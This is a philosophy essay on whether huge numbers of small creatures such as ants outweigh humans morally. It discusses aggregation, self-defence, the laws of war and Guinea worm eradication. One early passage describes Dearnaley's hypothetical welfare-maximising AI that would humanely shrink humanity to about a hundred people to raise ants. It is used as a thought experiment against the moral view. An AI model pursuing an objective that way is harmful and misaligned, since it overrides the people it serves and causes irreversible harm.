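Multiplying a small moral weight by a huge population favors 10³³ hostile aliens, and it also favors creatures that want nothing from us. About 20 quadrillion ants live on Earth. If each has even a small moral weight, their combined interests may far outweigh ours, and many animals are smaller and more numerous than ants. According to this objection, the baseline view is ruinous no matter how little weight it gives each being, because it counts so many of them.

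### Twenty quadrillion ants

Dearnaley works through the ant example in his series on designing an ethical system. He imagines a society that has built an AI system far more capable than people and told it to maximize the total welfare of every being with moral weight. If ants and people have equal weight, the ants outweigh 8 billion people by

(2 × 10¹⁶) / (8 × 10⁹) = 2.5 million to one

In Dearnaley's scenario, the food and medicine provided to humans would be negligible compared with the food, medicine, legal representation and local news provided to ants. An ant also needs only about a ten-millionth of the resources a person needs, so the AI could do more good by humanely reducing humanity to a breeding population of about a hundred and using the freed resources to raise ants. It would later replace the ants with something even smaller.

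The obvious reply is that an ant should count for less because it has a simpler mind. Dearnaley tries weights proportional to the logarithm of the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He chooses the logarithm because artificial neural networks improve by roughly equal steps each time their size doubles. A person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and an ant about 10⁸, so their weights are 14 and 8:

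Ants: 2 × 10¹⁶ × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹⁷

People: 8 × 10⁹ × 14 = 1.12 × 10¹¹

Even if moral weight scales with the logarithm of synapse count, ants together outweigh humanity by about 1.4 million to one. A person has a million times as many synapses as an ant, but the logarithm reduces this to a difference in weight of less than two to one, which does little to offset the ants' greater numbers. The two totals would be equal if each ant had 4 × 10⁻⁷, or one 2.5-millionth, of a person's weight.

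| Basis of the weight | Weight of an ant, if a person's is 1 | All ants against all people | Ants living on one person's resources, against that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1 | 2,500,000 to 1 | 10,000,000 to 1 |
| Logarithm of synapse count | 0.57 | 1,400,000 to 1 | 5,700,000 to 1 |
| Synapse count | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Resource needs | 10⁻⁷ | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 |

Dearnaley's proposed fix is to make a creature's weight proportional to the resources it needs. A society that spent a million dollars a year on each person would then spend ten cents on each ant. He thinks no other weighting will work. Unless every species has the same weight per unit of resources, the AI can raise the total by replacing one species with another, as the last column of the table shows.

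He calls the repair "a large and blatant fudge factor" and rightly says that no moral intuition supports it. Under the repair, an elephant would count for far more than a person because it needs far more food. If a species evolved to live on half as much food, its members' pain would count for half as much, although it hurt them just as badly.

The best rationale Dearnaley can find is that every species should have roughly the same total weight, shared among its members. But then humanity would have the same total weight whether it numbered a hundred or ten billion. Since a hundred people could each live a little better, the AI would have a reason to shrink the population. Dearnaley corrects this with an adjustment that makes each member's weight fall more slowly as the population grows. He would have to tune this adjustment separately for millions of species. He concludes that the scheme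 is impractical without superintelligent help and very advanced technology, and until then he would give animals only loaned weight.

### What the calculation assumes

Dearnaley's arithmetic is correct, but the baseline view does not by itself commit anyone to the assumptions behind it.

One assumption concerns welfare range, the distance between the worst and the best life a creature can have. In a footnote, Dearnaley rescales every creature's welfare so that an ant's range is as large as a person's. He does this to stop any creature from dominating the total through intensity of feeling, and admits that it lets ants dominate through numbers instead. Singer's principle that like interests count equally does not require this rescaling, so if an ant's worst agony is a thousandth as bad as a person's, Singer can count it as a thousandth.

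This is of limited help. If an ant has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and a thousandth of a human's welfare range, its expected claim is a ten-thousandth of a person's, and ants' combined claims still outweigh humanity's by 250 to 1. Giving simpler minds less weight, as Kagan's hierarchy does, would reverse this result only if it reduced each ant's claim by a further factor of more than 250.

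We also don't know that ants feel so little. *Thinking Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Deal In The World Is Surprisingly Intuitive*, a forum post, argues that dying insects often writhe for hours and seem to suffer intensely. It adds that a giant would be wrong to assume that we feel little because we are small. Size is a poor guide to pain, but writhing is weak evidence of intense pain, since a simple reflex might produce the same movements.

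Dearnaley also assumes that moral weight entitles a being to a share of society's resources. His AI has to feed predators on substitutes for meat, send tiny robots to stop them from hunting anyway, and provide birth control for every species. Warren's rule of no harm without good reason requires much less of us, because leaving 20 quadrillion ants in peace is no more of a burden than leaving one in peace.

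However, we can't always avoid harming insects without giving something up. Farmers kill insects when they plough, and drivers kill them on summer evenings. If we add up these deaths, the numbers matter again. It is also hard to see why an ant's suffering should give us a reason not to cause it but no reason to relieve it. The argument from sentience supports both reasons, so a defender of the baseline view can say that our duty to help ants is weaker than our duty not to harm them, but probably not that we have no duty to help them.

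The plan to replace people with ants also depends on the assumption that the welfare of ants who do not yet exist counts as much as the welfare of people who do. The baseline view leaves this open, as it does for the aliens' proposed colony. But living ants already outnumber us by millions to one, so even if we ignore future ants, their claims outweigh ours if we may add them without limit.

### Sebo's acceptance of the arithmetic

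Dearnaley wrote up the ant calculation after another LessWrong user recommended Jeff Sebo's *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), which he enjoyed but wished had more numbers. In the paper, Sebo works out the implications of small animals for classical utilitarianism, which measures welfare as pleasure minus pain. He adopts this theory to keep the discussion simple, and says that in practice most people should follow a mixed theory that includes rights.

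Sebo's title plays on the "repugnant conclusion" of the philosopher Derek Parfit. Two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each have almost twice the total pleasure of a million people with a million units each, and many people would prefer the larger population. But if we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we end with an immense number of people who have one unit each, and a vastly larger total than we started with. In Sebo's version, ants replace the people with barely pleasant lives. If we had to choose between creating a human population and an ant population with more total pleasure, a utilitarian should choose the ants, other things being equal.

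Sebo extends the problem to creatures that are very unlikely to be sentient, and calls this "Pascal's bugging". If there are enough of them, their combined expected welfare can outweigh everyone else's, even if the chance that each feels anything is astronomically small. He cites an informal estimate that the world's animals have between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons, most of them in small arthropods, fish and nematodes, which are tiny worms with about 300 neurons each. Eight billion human brains contain roughly 7 × 10²⁰, less than 1 per cent of the lower figure.

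Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory, rather than avoid them by giving up the idea that more total pleasure is always better or by ignoring extremely small probabilities. He suspects that we find the conclusions absurd because of self-interest and prejudice.

Sebo guesses that utilitarians need not prioritize creating small animals, such as ants, any time soon, for three reasons. We have little idea how to give insects good lives. Many small animals produce huge numbers of young that soon die, so their lives may contain more pain than pleasure, and in that case adding more of them would make the world worse. Our survival also matters to other animals, because what happens to humanity will probably determine how many sentient beings can live in the distant future and how well they live. Sebo still thinks we should consider insects much more than we do when we clear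 forests or plan farms. He also suggests that the value of climate change over some period could depend mainly on its effects on small animals, if a warmer world favors them.

These considerations make the conclusion much less alarming in practice, but the protection they give human beings is oddly conditional. If our interests come first only because we may one day look after everyone else, we would lose that priority if we were no longer needed as caretakers. Sebo expects that utilitarians in the far future might have to favor very different beings.

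In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of recent books by Sebo, Birch and the anthropologist Webb Keane, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves "radical deprioritization". They note that someone might find this absurd enough to justify rejecting any principle that seems to require it. But the result depends on several principles together, so we could reject the principle that ants count, or keep it and reject the principle that enough small claims always outweigh a large one.

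### Claims too small to weigh against a life

Most people already reject adding up harms without limit, even when only humans are involved. Suppose a hospital can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or spare a huge number of people a mild headache. If harms add up without limit, enough headaches outweigh the death. Many people deny this, yet accept that enough cases of paraplegia would outweigh the death. Philosophers call the view that combines these judgments limited aggregation.

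Scanlon proposed a version of limited aggregation, quoted in Tomlin (2017), *On Limited Aggregation*. If a lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one, we should take into account how many people face each. Otherwise we should simply prevent the greater harm. Scanlon later remarked that this part of his book seemed to him the least satisfactory, as Zhang (2024) reports in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*.

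Frances Kamm argued that no number of sore throats can add up to a reason to let a stranger die, because each of us has a duty to put up with a sore throat if that would save the stranger's life.

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) turned these ideas into a general principle. A person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain from our help and the worse off she would be without it. We first discard every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing against it, and then satisfy the greatest total of the remaining claims. To decide whether a claim is too weak, we imagine being the person who has it, with as much concern for ourselves as morality permits. If we could then put that claim before the stronger claim of a stranger, it is relevant.

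Suppose the dying patient's claim has a strength of 100, a claim to avoid paraplegia 10, and a claim to avoid a headache 0.001. Someone may spend his own resources on preventing his paraplegia rather than on saving a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant, and eleven cases of it outweigh the death by 110 to 100. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so on Voorhoeve's principle headaches count for nothing against the death, however many there are. Simple addition would instead let 200,000 headaches outweigh the death by 200 to 100.

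Suppose an ant's claim to go on living has a strength of 0.0001. If claims simply add up, those of all the ants on Earth would equal those of 20 billion dying people. An ant can't consider whether to put itself before a stranger, so we have to ask instead whether a person with as little at stake could justifiably put herself first. She could not, because she would have only a tenth of a headache at stake. The ants' claims are therefore irrelevant when weighed against the patient's life, however many ants there are.

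Ants' claims can still count when less is at stake. Imagine a gardener who wants to pour boiling water on a nest of 5,000 ants to make his lawn slightly flatter. His claim to a flatter lawn has a strength of 0.001, and each ant's claim is a tenth as strong, the same ratio as between paraplegia and death. If that ratio makes the ants' claims relevant, they add up to 0.5, and he should leave the nest alone. Having an irrelevant claim is therefore different from lacking moral standing. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) mentions Victor Tadros's view that a threat to someone else's life defeats the power of a lost finger to create a duty. The finger's owner still matters, and we would have to save the finger if nobody were dying.

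This defense relies on measuring claims by how much welfare is at stake. A critic could object that an ant, like a person, loses everything when it dies, so the two losses are comparable and the ants' claims are relevant after all. But a being that loses everything may still lose very little, and we measure human losses by their size too. With larger animals, the stakes are often high enough to be relevant to serious human interests. *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts* applies the approach to wildlife management, where it takes into account the kind of interest at stake, its relative importance and the number of individuals affected.

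Limited aggregation fits many people's judgments. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64 per cent thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Only 4 per cent thought that both could. Most of the respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. Defenders of the view also disagree about where to draw the line. Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, criticizes as absurd Kamm's claim that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia could not outweigh one death.

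### The lifeboat that turns around

Critics have long objected that on Voorhoeve's principle, an option we will not choose can change what we ought to do. Suppose we can prevent either a thousand cases of paraplegia or the loss of a billion fingers, and the principle favors the fingers. If we then learn that we could save one person's life instead, the fingers may become irrelevant, in which case we should prevent the paraplegia, even though we still let the person die. Voorhoeve replies that promises work the same way. You may keep your spare room empty rather than take in an asylum seeker. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker instead. This seems a good reply, because a claim can rule out one option even when we are not required to satisfy that claim.

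Tomlin's objection is harder to answer. A lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people who face mild impairment or 10 who face severe impairment. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, and 10 mild cases outweigh one severe case, so the crew heads for the 100. The crew then learns that a 101st person in that group is dying. Severe impairment is relevant to death, but mild impairment is not, so if we compare every claim with the strongest one present, the 100 mild cases no longer count. Ten severe cases outweigh one death, so the crew must turn around and help the 10, abandoning the larger group because someone in it has a more urgent need.

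We could avoid this by comparing each claim only with the claims on the other side. The 100 mild cases would then still count, since they compete only with severe impairment. But Tomlin shows that this treats equal claims unequally. Suppose that 10 people facing severe impairment only just outweigh one dying person. We then add one person with mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion people with mild impairment to the other side. The one added to the dying person's side counts, because nobody on the other side is dying, and may be enough to make that side win. The billion do not count, because their claims are compared with a death.

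These problems are serious, and they arise in ordinary medical decisions because real groups of patients rarely have identical needs. Philosophers are still working on them, and Mann's doctoral thesis (2026) develops and defends a version of the view. We may still be right that no number of headaches outweighs a life, even if every existing formula is wrong.

### Rights that do not add up

Some philosophers reject combined totals altogether. Henning (2023) explains that some of them even deny that we ought to save a larger group of people rather than a smaller one. This view prevents the ants' small moral weights from adding up, but it is hard to accept, because most people think that a rescuer should save five strangers rather than one if she can't save all six.

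A theory of rights can rule out some of the same conclusions without rejecting addition in every case. If each human being has a right not to be killed for someone else's benefit, the AI may not reduce humanity to a hundred people, whatever the ants would gain. Tomlin observes that someone can think enough headaches outweigh a death when we choose whom to save, yet deny that we may kill a person to prevent headaches. Such rights do not settle how we should spend money on health care, since an ant clinic violates nobody's right not to be killed. To settle that, we also need a limit on adding, a stronger duty to help people than to help ants, or an extremely small weight for each ant.

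Giving ants no weight would not remove the difficulty, even if it were simpler. Everyone in the headache case is human and has full moral standing, and simple addition still implies that we should let the patient die. The fault must lie in how we add the claims. In a discussion on LessWrong, Dearnaley himself agreed in principle to giving sentient animals some unspecified amount of pro tanto consideration, but he objected to giving them a weight equal to ours or within a few orders of magnitude of it.

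The number of ants also doesn't support a view on which moral weight depends on coexistence. Ants have lived alongside us for as long as humans have existed, and they have never threatened to destroy us. If their number is a reason to give them no weight, it is equally a reason to give none to 20 quadrillion peaceful allies.

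## Self-defence, war and the limits of coexistence

A creature that is trying to kill us seems a better candidate for zero moral weight than a peaceful ant. Dearnaley gives enemy combatants and dangerous carnivores that are loose only negligible weight, mostly because peace may come later or the animals may be moved to a reserve, and he appeals to the right of self-defence. If a man tries to kill me and I can save myself only by killing him, I may do so, and the law will not treat me as a criminal. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists accepts this, but it is a further claim that the man has almost no moral weight.

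John Locke seems to take the same step in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He wrote that a person may destroy someone who makes war on him "for the same reason that he may kill a wolf or a lion", since such people follow no rule but force. Elsewhere he compared a murderer to a lion or a tiger, with which people can have neither society nor security. Both passages sound very much like the contingent view.

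Locke's comparison of an aggressor to a wolf holds only for as long as the aggressor is dangerous. Locke allowed the innocent party to destroy him only "until the aggressor offers peace" and undertakes to repair the wrongs he has done, which a wolf cannot do. He also thought that I may kill a robber who attacks me for my coat, because I cannot tell what else he will take, but that I may only go to law against a thief who has already got away with everything I own. He did let the victor in a just war enslave captured aggressors, on the ground that they had forfeited their lives, but he denied the victor any power over their wives and children, who had done nothing wrong. In his account people lose protection through their own acts, and later philosophers developed this idea into the concept of liability to harm.

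### What an attacker loses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) contrasts two ways of justifying a killing. Suppose an engineer can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. If she may divert it, that is because his death is the lesser evil. The workman keeps his right not to be killed, so a slight gain would not justify killing him, and many people think somebody owes his family compensation. Now suppose a jealous man attacks his rival with a knife. The rival may kill him even to save only one life, owes him nothing afterward, and does him no injustice. The usual explanation is that the attacker is liable, because he has lost his right against this particular harm. Neither justification implies that the dead person's life was worth nothing.

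Liability also has limits. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can prevent it only with a flamethrower. Using it would be disproportionate, so Victoria must put up with the slap. Defensive harm must also be necessary. In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) imagined a driver who hates you and chases you around a meadow in his truck. You have an antitank gun, and you may blow up the truck and kill him if nothing else will stop him. If waving the gun and shouting would stop him, shooting would be wrong.

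Necessity does not always require the least total harm. Suppose a victim can escape by pushing his attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping, which will break his own arm. Most of us would let him push, although a broken leg is worse. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, similarly thinks that a victim should break his attacker's arm rather than injure a bystander less severely. One explanation is that harm to a liable person counts for less. If a broken leg is 40 units of harm, a broken arm is 30, and harm to the attacker counts half, then pushing counts as 20 units and jumping as 30.

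However, the discount must be far smaller than Dearnaley's. Suppose dying is a harm of 1,000 units and harms to the attacker count at a thousandth of their usual weight. Killing him then counts as a harm of only 1 unit, so the victim would be allowed to kill him to avoid a bruise of 2 units, which is as disproportionate as the flamethrower.

Dearnaley could answer that he withholds weight from an attacker only until he finds a less extreme defense. This gives the right result whenever a gentler defense is found, but the defender has to look for one before knowing whether it exists. If the attacker's weight is negligible during the search, the defender has hardly any reason to look, so the reason to spare the attacker must already exist during the attack.

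Philosophers disagree about whether needless force wrongs the attacker. Some hold that he is liable only to the least harmful defense that would work. Others think his liability depends only on what he has done, so needless force is wrong but does not wrong him. Steinhoff (2015) takes a middle position in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, arguing that culpable aggressors lose certain rights even against unnecessary force, by a principle of reciprocity, while innocent aggressors lose only their right against necessary force. Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong argue that even a culpable attacker keeps a humanitarian right, based on his urgent needs, against serious harm that others could avoid inflicting with little sacrifice.

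### Threats without fault

Some people who endanger us have done nothing wrong, so a permission to kill them can't rest on their guilt. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined that you are at the bottom of a deep well when someone throws an innocent man down it. Your body will cushion his fall, so he will live and you will die, unless you disintegrate him with your ray gun. Nozick thought different principles must apply to innocent threats than to other innocent people, but he did not work them out.

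Thomson argues that you may kill an innocent threat. She first changes the story of the truck, so that a villain has injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The driver is now blameless, but she thinks you may still blow up the truck. In her next case you are sunbathing on your deck when a villain pushes a heavy man off the cliff above. He will crush you unless you shift your awning, which will send him down to his death on the road. Thomson thinks you may shift it. Her reasoning, with some steps left out, is this:

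1. You have a right that the falling man not kill you.
2. If he kills you, he will violate that right, even though he is not at fault and is not doing anything.
3. He will kill you unless you kill him.
4. So, in these circumstances, he has no right that you not kill him.

A bystander is not about to violate anybody's rights, so he keeps his own. If villains starve you in a dungeon and bring in a baby to tempt you, you may not eat the baby, even to save your life. Thomson also rejects the explanation that self-defence is permitted because each of us may favour himself. On her account, a stranger could shift the awning to deflect the falling man away from you, and the falling man may not fight back.

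Her critics object that a falling stone would then violate your rights too. One reply is that only moral agents can violate rights, because only they have duties to fail in. On this view the stone violates no rights, but neither does a tiger, which is not a moral agent either. Anyone who gives this reply therefore needs another justification for shooting a tiger that is attacking a child. The obvious one is that the child's life outweighs the tiger's, which assumes that the tiger's life has some moral weight.

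Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, denies that you may kill the man falling down the well. He imagines that you could stop a runaway trolley with a grenade, but that the explosion would kill an innocent person lying beside the track. He thinks you may not throw it, and that the same holds if the person is trapped inside the trolley, because the person's location should not matter. If you may not kill the person in the trolley, Otsuka does not see how you could be permitted to kill someone whose own body is the falling object.

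Otsuka now relies more on a case of Thomson's in which you can escape an oncoming subway train only by squeezing into a small alcove and crushing the person already in it. He thinks this is plainly wrong and morally no different from vaporizing the falling man. But he allows you to kill a blameless person who is responsible for the threat she poses. His example is a foreign dignitary who draws a pistol because somebody has projected a realistic hologram of a gun onto your outstretched hand. She is of sound mind, controls what she does and knows that it is dangerous, whereas the falling man controls nothing.

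According to Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), Otsuka considers the objection that someone could reverse the argument. A reader who is surer that we may kill a threat than that we must spare a bystander could conclude that we may kill bystanders. Helen Frowe instead argues that the cases differ because killing a bystander treats him as a tool, while killing a threat only removes a danger.

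In *Nonresponsible Killers*, McMahan (2018) defends Otsuka against her. In his example, an armed group has abducted, lied to and drugged a boy of about 12, who is about to shoot a soldier fighting in a just war. The boy is not responsible for his actions, so he has not lost his right to life, and his death would not be a lesser evil than the soldier's. McMahan concludes that it is normally wrong to kill such a person to save only one other. He once held this view about all innocent threats, but no longer holds it about those who, like the dignitary, are responsible but blameless.

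McMahan admits he shares the intuition that killing the boy is permissible, but he suspects that we confuse permission with excuse and carry over judgments from ordinary cases in which the attacker is guilty. He also imagines that an innocent person has already fallen on the victim, who will soon die without a new organ. A surgeon arrives and could save the victim by taking one from the person who fell, but this would kill her. Almost everyone would forbid this. Yet if we may kill her while she is falling, her protection depends on whether help arrives just before or just after she lands.

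This is a strong challenge to Thomson's view, though most people will find it even harder to believe that the soldier must let the boy shoot him. The dispute about standing doesn't depend on who is right. Thomson permits the killing and Otsuka and McMahan forbid it, but none of them thinks that the falling man or the boy has stopped mattering. Shannon Brandt Ford argues that where both could survive, defenders must share the harm or the risk equally with someone who threatens them through no fault of their own, a duty that would make no sense if that person had no moral weight.

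### Wounded and captured enemies

Wars test the contingent view on a larger scale, because governments have written down what soldiers owe an enemy. Common Article 3 appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and governs conflicts within a state, such as civil wars. The text in the International Commission of Jurists' *Geneva Conventions art 3* (2014) covers people who have laid down their arms or are out of the fighting because of wounds, sickness or detention. The parties must treat them humanely "in all circumstances", and the article forbids murder, mutilation and torture "at any time and in any place". According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, humanitarian organizations may invoke these principles even during unrest too slight to count as an armed conflict.

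Additional Protocol I of 1977, which applies to wars between states, is more detailed. Article 41 forbids soldiers to attack an enemy who is in their power, who clearly intends to surrender, or who is too badly hurt to defend himself, as long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. If a patrol captures soldiers in unusual conditions of combat and cannot evacuate them, it must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. Article 35 also protects enemies who are still fighting by banning weapons and methods that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

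Two centuries earlier, Hume explained such rules the way the contingent view does. In his *Enquiry*, he called war a suspension of justice between the two sides and said the laws of war replace justice because they are useful in that situation. He concluded that a civilized nation fighting barbarians who kept no rules should stop following its own wherever they no longer served a purpose.

Hume's explanation is largely right. Soldiers surrender sooner if they expect decent treatment, each side wants the other to look after its prisoners, and massacres make it harder to negotiate a peace. These were probably major reasons why governments signed the conventions. But the law now differs from Hume's view of enemies who keep no rules. The Third Geneva Convention forbids reprisals against prisoners of war, so a government may not torture its prisoners even if the enemy tortures prisoners.

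Making protection depend on reciprocity is dangerous. In 1941 German commanders defended their treatment of Soviet prisoners partly by arguing that the Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners of war. About 3 million of the roughly 5.7 million Soviet prisoners died. A defender of alliances can fairly call this a misuse of the idea, since decent treatment would have encouraged surrenders and served Germany better. But that objection leaves out the harm to the prisoners, which was the worst part.

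The contingent view has most difficulty with an enemy who can have no part in any future peace. Suppose two soldiers find a mortally wounded enemy who will die by evening. His comrades are dead, and nobody will learn what happened to him. If his moral weight depends on the chance of a later alliance, he has none, and the soldiers may hurt him for fun. A defender of the view could reply that armies need rules without exceptions, because soldiers judge badly under stress and secrets get out. This explains why the army should have a rule against hurting him, but not why the soldiers would be wronging him, as most people think they would.

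Article 35's ban on needlessly painful weapons raises a related problem. It protects an enemy even while he is shooting at us, which is when his weight should be lowest on Dearnaley's account. Governments may have accepted the ban only because they feared such weapons themselves, so it isn't proof that enemies have standing. But suppose only one side had a bullet that disabled soldiers no better than an ordinary one and left them in agony for days. Few people would think the bullet was acceptable just because the other side couldn't use it in return.

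### When both sides cannot live

Some duties may still depend on whether coexistence is feasible, meaning that two parties can both live without either having to accept grave harm from the other. On a middle position, close to Hume's, duties of justice depend on this but standing does not. Hume thought rules of property lapse when they stop being useful, so he allowed shipwreck survivors to seize whatever would keep them afloat, whoever owned it, and the people of a starving city to open the granaries without the owners' consent.

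In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave the name "circumstances of justice" to the conditions Hume had in mind, under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary. In these conditions, people share a territory, they are similar enough in strength that none can dominate the rest, their plans conflict, and resources are moderately scarce. If there were plenty of everything, nobody would need rules for sharing, and in extreme scarcity the rules would break down.

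Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka apply this idea to animals in *Zoopolis* (2011). They hold that every sentient animal has inviolable basic rights, including a right not to be killed for someone else's benefit. They also propose that domesticated animals be our fellow citizens, that wild animals form sovereign communities on their own territory, and that pigeons and other wild creatures living among us be residents without full citizenship.

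But these rights bind us only where we can respect them without endangering our own existence. People who can survive only by hunting are not in the circumstances of justice with their prey, whereas most people in rich countries could live well without killing animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka add that we should try to create these circumstances where they are missing.

Suppose elephants raid a poor village's maize every year, and losing the harvest would mean starvation. If shooting the elephants is the only way to save the crop, the villagers do them no injustice. If a charity then offers a fence hung with beehives, which elephants tend to avoid, the villagers must put it up. Even before the offer, either the villagers had a duty to look for such a fence or the outside world had a duty to provide one.

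This last duty is hard to explain if all our duties toward elephants depend on coexistence. If we owe them nothing while coexistence is impossible, we cannot owe it to them to make it possible. The villagers might want the fence for their own safety, but if rifles were cheaper they would have no reason to prefer it. Rawls held that people have a natural duty to help establish just arrangements where they can do so without too much burden on themselves. To extend that duty to elephants, we have to assume that their interests already count.

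*Zoopolis* faces its own difficulty because Donaldson and Kymlicka permit a starving hunter to kill a seal, while Thomson's starving prisoner may not eat the baby. The seal is no more responsible for the hunter's hunger than the baby is for the prisoner's. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy, and Thomson mentions that some people think this was partly excusable, though wrong. Someone who thinks the sailors did wrong but the hunter does not gives the seal a weaker right than the boy. A graded view of moral weight like Kagan's can accept this. Someone who thinks that seals and people have the same inviolable rights will find it harder to accept, unless extreme scarcity also permits killing innocent human beings.

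The middle position therefore needs an account of which duties lapse. Claims to territory and to a share of resources lapse most easily, because they are claims to what has run out. A right not to be killed lapses less easily, and perhaps only when the being is itself the danger. The reason against causing pointless pain need not lapse, since we almost never have to cause it to live.

### Outweighed or worthless

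These cases suggest four ways to tell whether we think a dangerous being is outweighed or think it worthless. Suppose a leopard has killed two people in a village. The villagers can shoot it, leave out a slow poison, or trap it and move it to a distant forest. Each method would protect them equally well, and that protection is worth 100 units. Trapping costs them 1 unit of extra work. The leopard would lose 40 units if they shot it, 90 if they poisoned it and 5 if they trapped it. The formula from the beginning of the report gives these scores:

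| Weight of the leopard | Shoot | Poison | Trap and move | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96 | 91 | 98.5 | Trap and move |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 98.95 | Shoot |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 99 | Shoot or poison |

The most sensitive test of moral standing is whether needless cruelty is wrong. Poison protects the villagers no better than a bullet and hurts the leopard more, so it is the worse choice unless the leopard has no moral weight. The leopard has standing if poisoning it would still seem wrong because of what it does to the leopard, even if nobody else knew or minded and the poisoner's character did not suffer.

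Another test is whether we must use the least harmful means that will work. The villagers should take the extra trouble to trap the leopard if its weight is above about 0.03, so they should trap it at 0.1 but may shoot it at 0.01. As with the landowner's toad, refusing to take extra trouble over a gentler method does not show a weight of zero, but willingness to take it for the animal's sake is good evidence of a weight above zero. McMahan makes a similar point about people. A man who kills one innocent person to save many may accept a substantial burden to make her death painless, and this shows that he treats her as someone who matters in her own right. The test is less clear for human attackers who, unlike leopards, are guilty, because Steinhoff and others deny that needless force always wrongs them.

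Regret may be fitting even when the villagers have done nothing wrong, as when they have no trap and have to shoot. At a weight of 0.1, the score is then 96 and not 100, and the missing 4 units are the leopard's loss. Regret for that loss differs from guilt, and whether it is fitting doesn't depend on what the villagers happen to feel. People who have just buried two neighbors may feel only relief. A puzzle about self-defense suggests that even the deaths of guilty attackers are regrettable. If a gang is trying to murder one person, she may kill several of them, and each killing is proportionate when judged alone. Yet many people think there must be a limit to how many she may kill. The number of attackers could not matter if they had no weight, and some philosophers explain the limit by saying that the deaths of liable people are still bad and that the badness adds up.

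The remaining test is whether duties return when the danger ends. Once the leopard is in the trap, the villagers would gain nothing by killing it and it would lose 40 units, so they should let it live if its weight is anything above zero. Dearnaley agrees about captured carnivores and enemies who surrender, so ordinary cases do not distinguish his view from the baseline view. In a case that does, the danger must end without any prospect of an alliance, as it does with the dying man in the ruined house. Any duty the soldiers have to give him water would rest on his thirst and the fact that they have water.

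## The Guinea worm as a counterexample

Villagers can move a leopard to another forest, but they can't move a Guinea worm anywhere harmless, because it matures only inside a mammal and leaves through its host's skin. Dearnaley therefore used it as a real example of a creature we can never live with, and argued that its moral weight is zero. He pointed out that former US president Jimmy Carter, who had a reputation for unusual goodness, spent his later years trying to make the species extinct. Dearnaley said he had never heard anyone criticize Carter for it.

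### The worm and the campaign against it

*Dracunculus medinensis* is a nematode, or roundworm. People usually catch it by drinking pond water containing water fleas, tiny crustaceans that have swallowed its larvae. The fleas die in the stomach, and the larvae pass through the gut wall into the body, where they grow and mate. Over 10 to 14 months, a fertilized female grows up to a meter long and about as thick as spaghetti. She then causes a burning blister, usually on the lower leg, and begins to come out. The World Health Organization (WHO) *Summary of the Fortieth Meeting of the International Task Force* (2026) explains that water soothes the pain but also stimulates the worm to release thousands of larvae. If the victim wades into a pond for relief, water fleas there eat the larvae and the cycle starts again.

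The disease rarely kills, but no drug or vaccine works against it. As described in MDLinx's *A parasite that puts up a fight*, the worm must not break, so someone has to wrap it in gauze and pull it out gently over days or weeks. According to HeadTopics' *Guinea worm disease*, a health guide based on WHO's information, victims may be unable to work, farm or go to school for weeks or months. Attempts to pull the worm out often cause infections that make the disability last longer.

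In 1986 about 3.5 million people a year caught Guinea worm disease, in some 20 countries in Africa and Asia. The Carter Center has led the campaign against it since then. Volunteers hand out cloth filters for drinking water, keep patients away from ponds, and treat the ponds with temephos, which kills water fleas. The Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports only 10 human cases in 2025, the fewest ever recorded. The Center called that figure provisional, but WHO gives the same number in a statement carried by allAfrica (2026). *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026), the Center's May 29 newsletter, lists one human case so far in 2026, a 29-year-old Ethiopian man whose worm emerged in January.

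Even so, WHO admits in *Dracunculiasis eradication* (2026) that its target "still feels some distance away", partly because of infections in other animals. Dearnaley wrote that the adult worm's only hosts are humans and, recently, dogs, and that only about ten adults remain in people. He was right about people, but the Carter Center (2026), in its figures from the campaign's 2026 review, counts 694 human cases and animal infections for 2025. Of these, 684 were in animals, including 445 in Cameroon.

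Most of these animals were dogs, and some were cats. Baboons seem to sustain transmission in Ethiopia, and small wild carnivores such as genets may do the same in South Sudan. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026) lists one worm for each of the ten human patients of 2025, but a total of 289 worms for Chad alone. Genetic analysis along the Chad-Cameroon border has found a single population of worms moving among people, dogs and cats.

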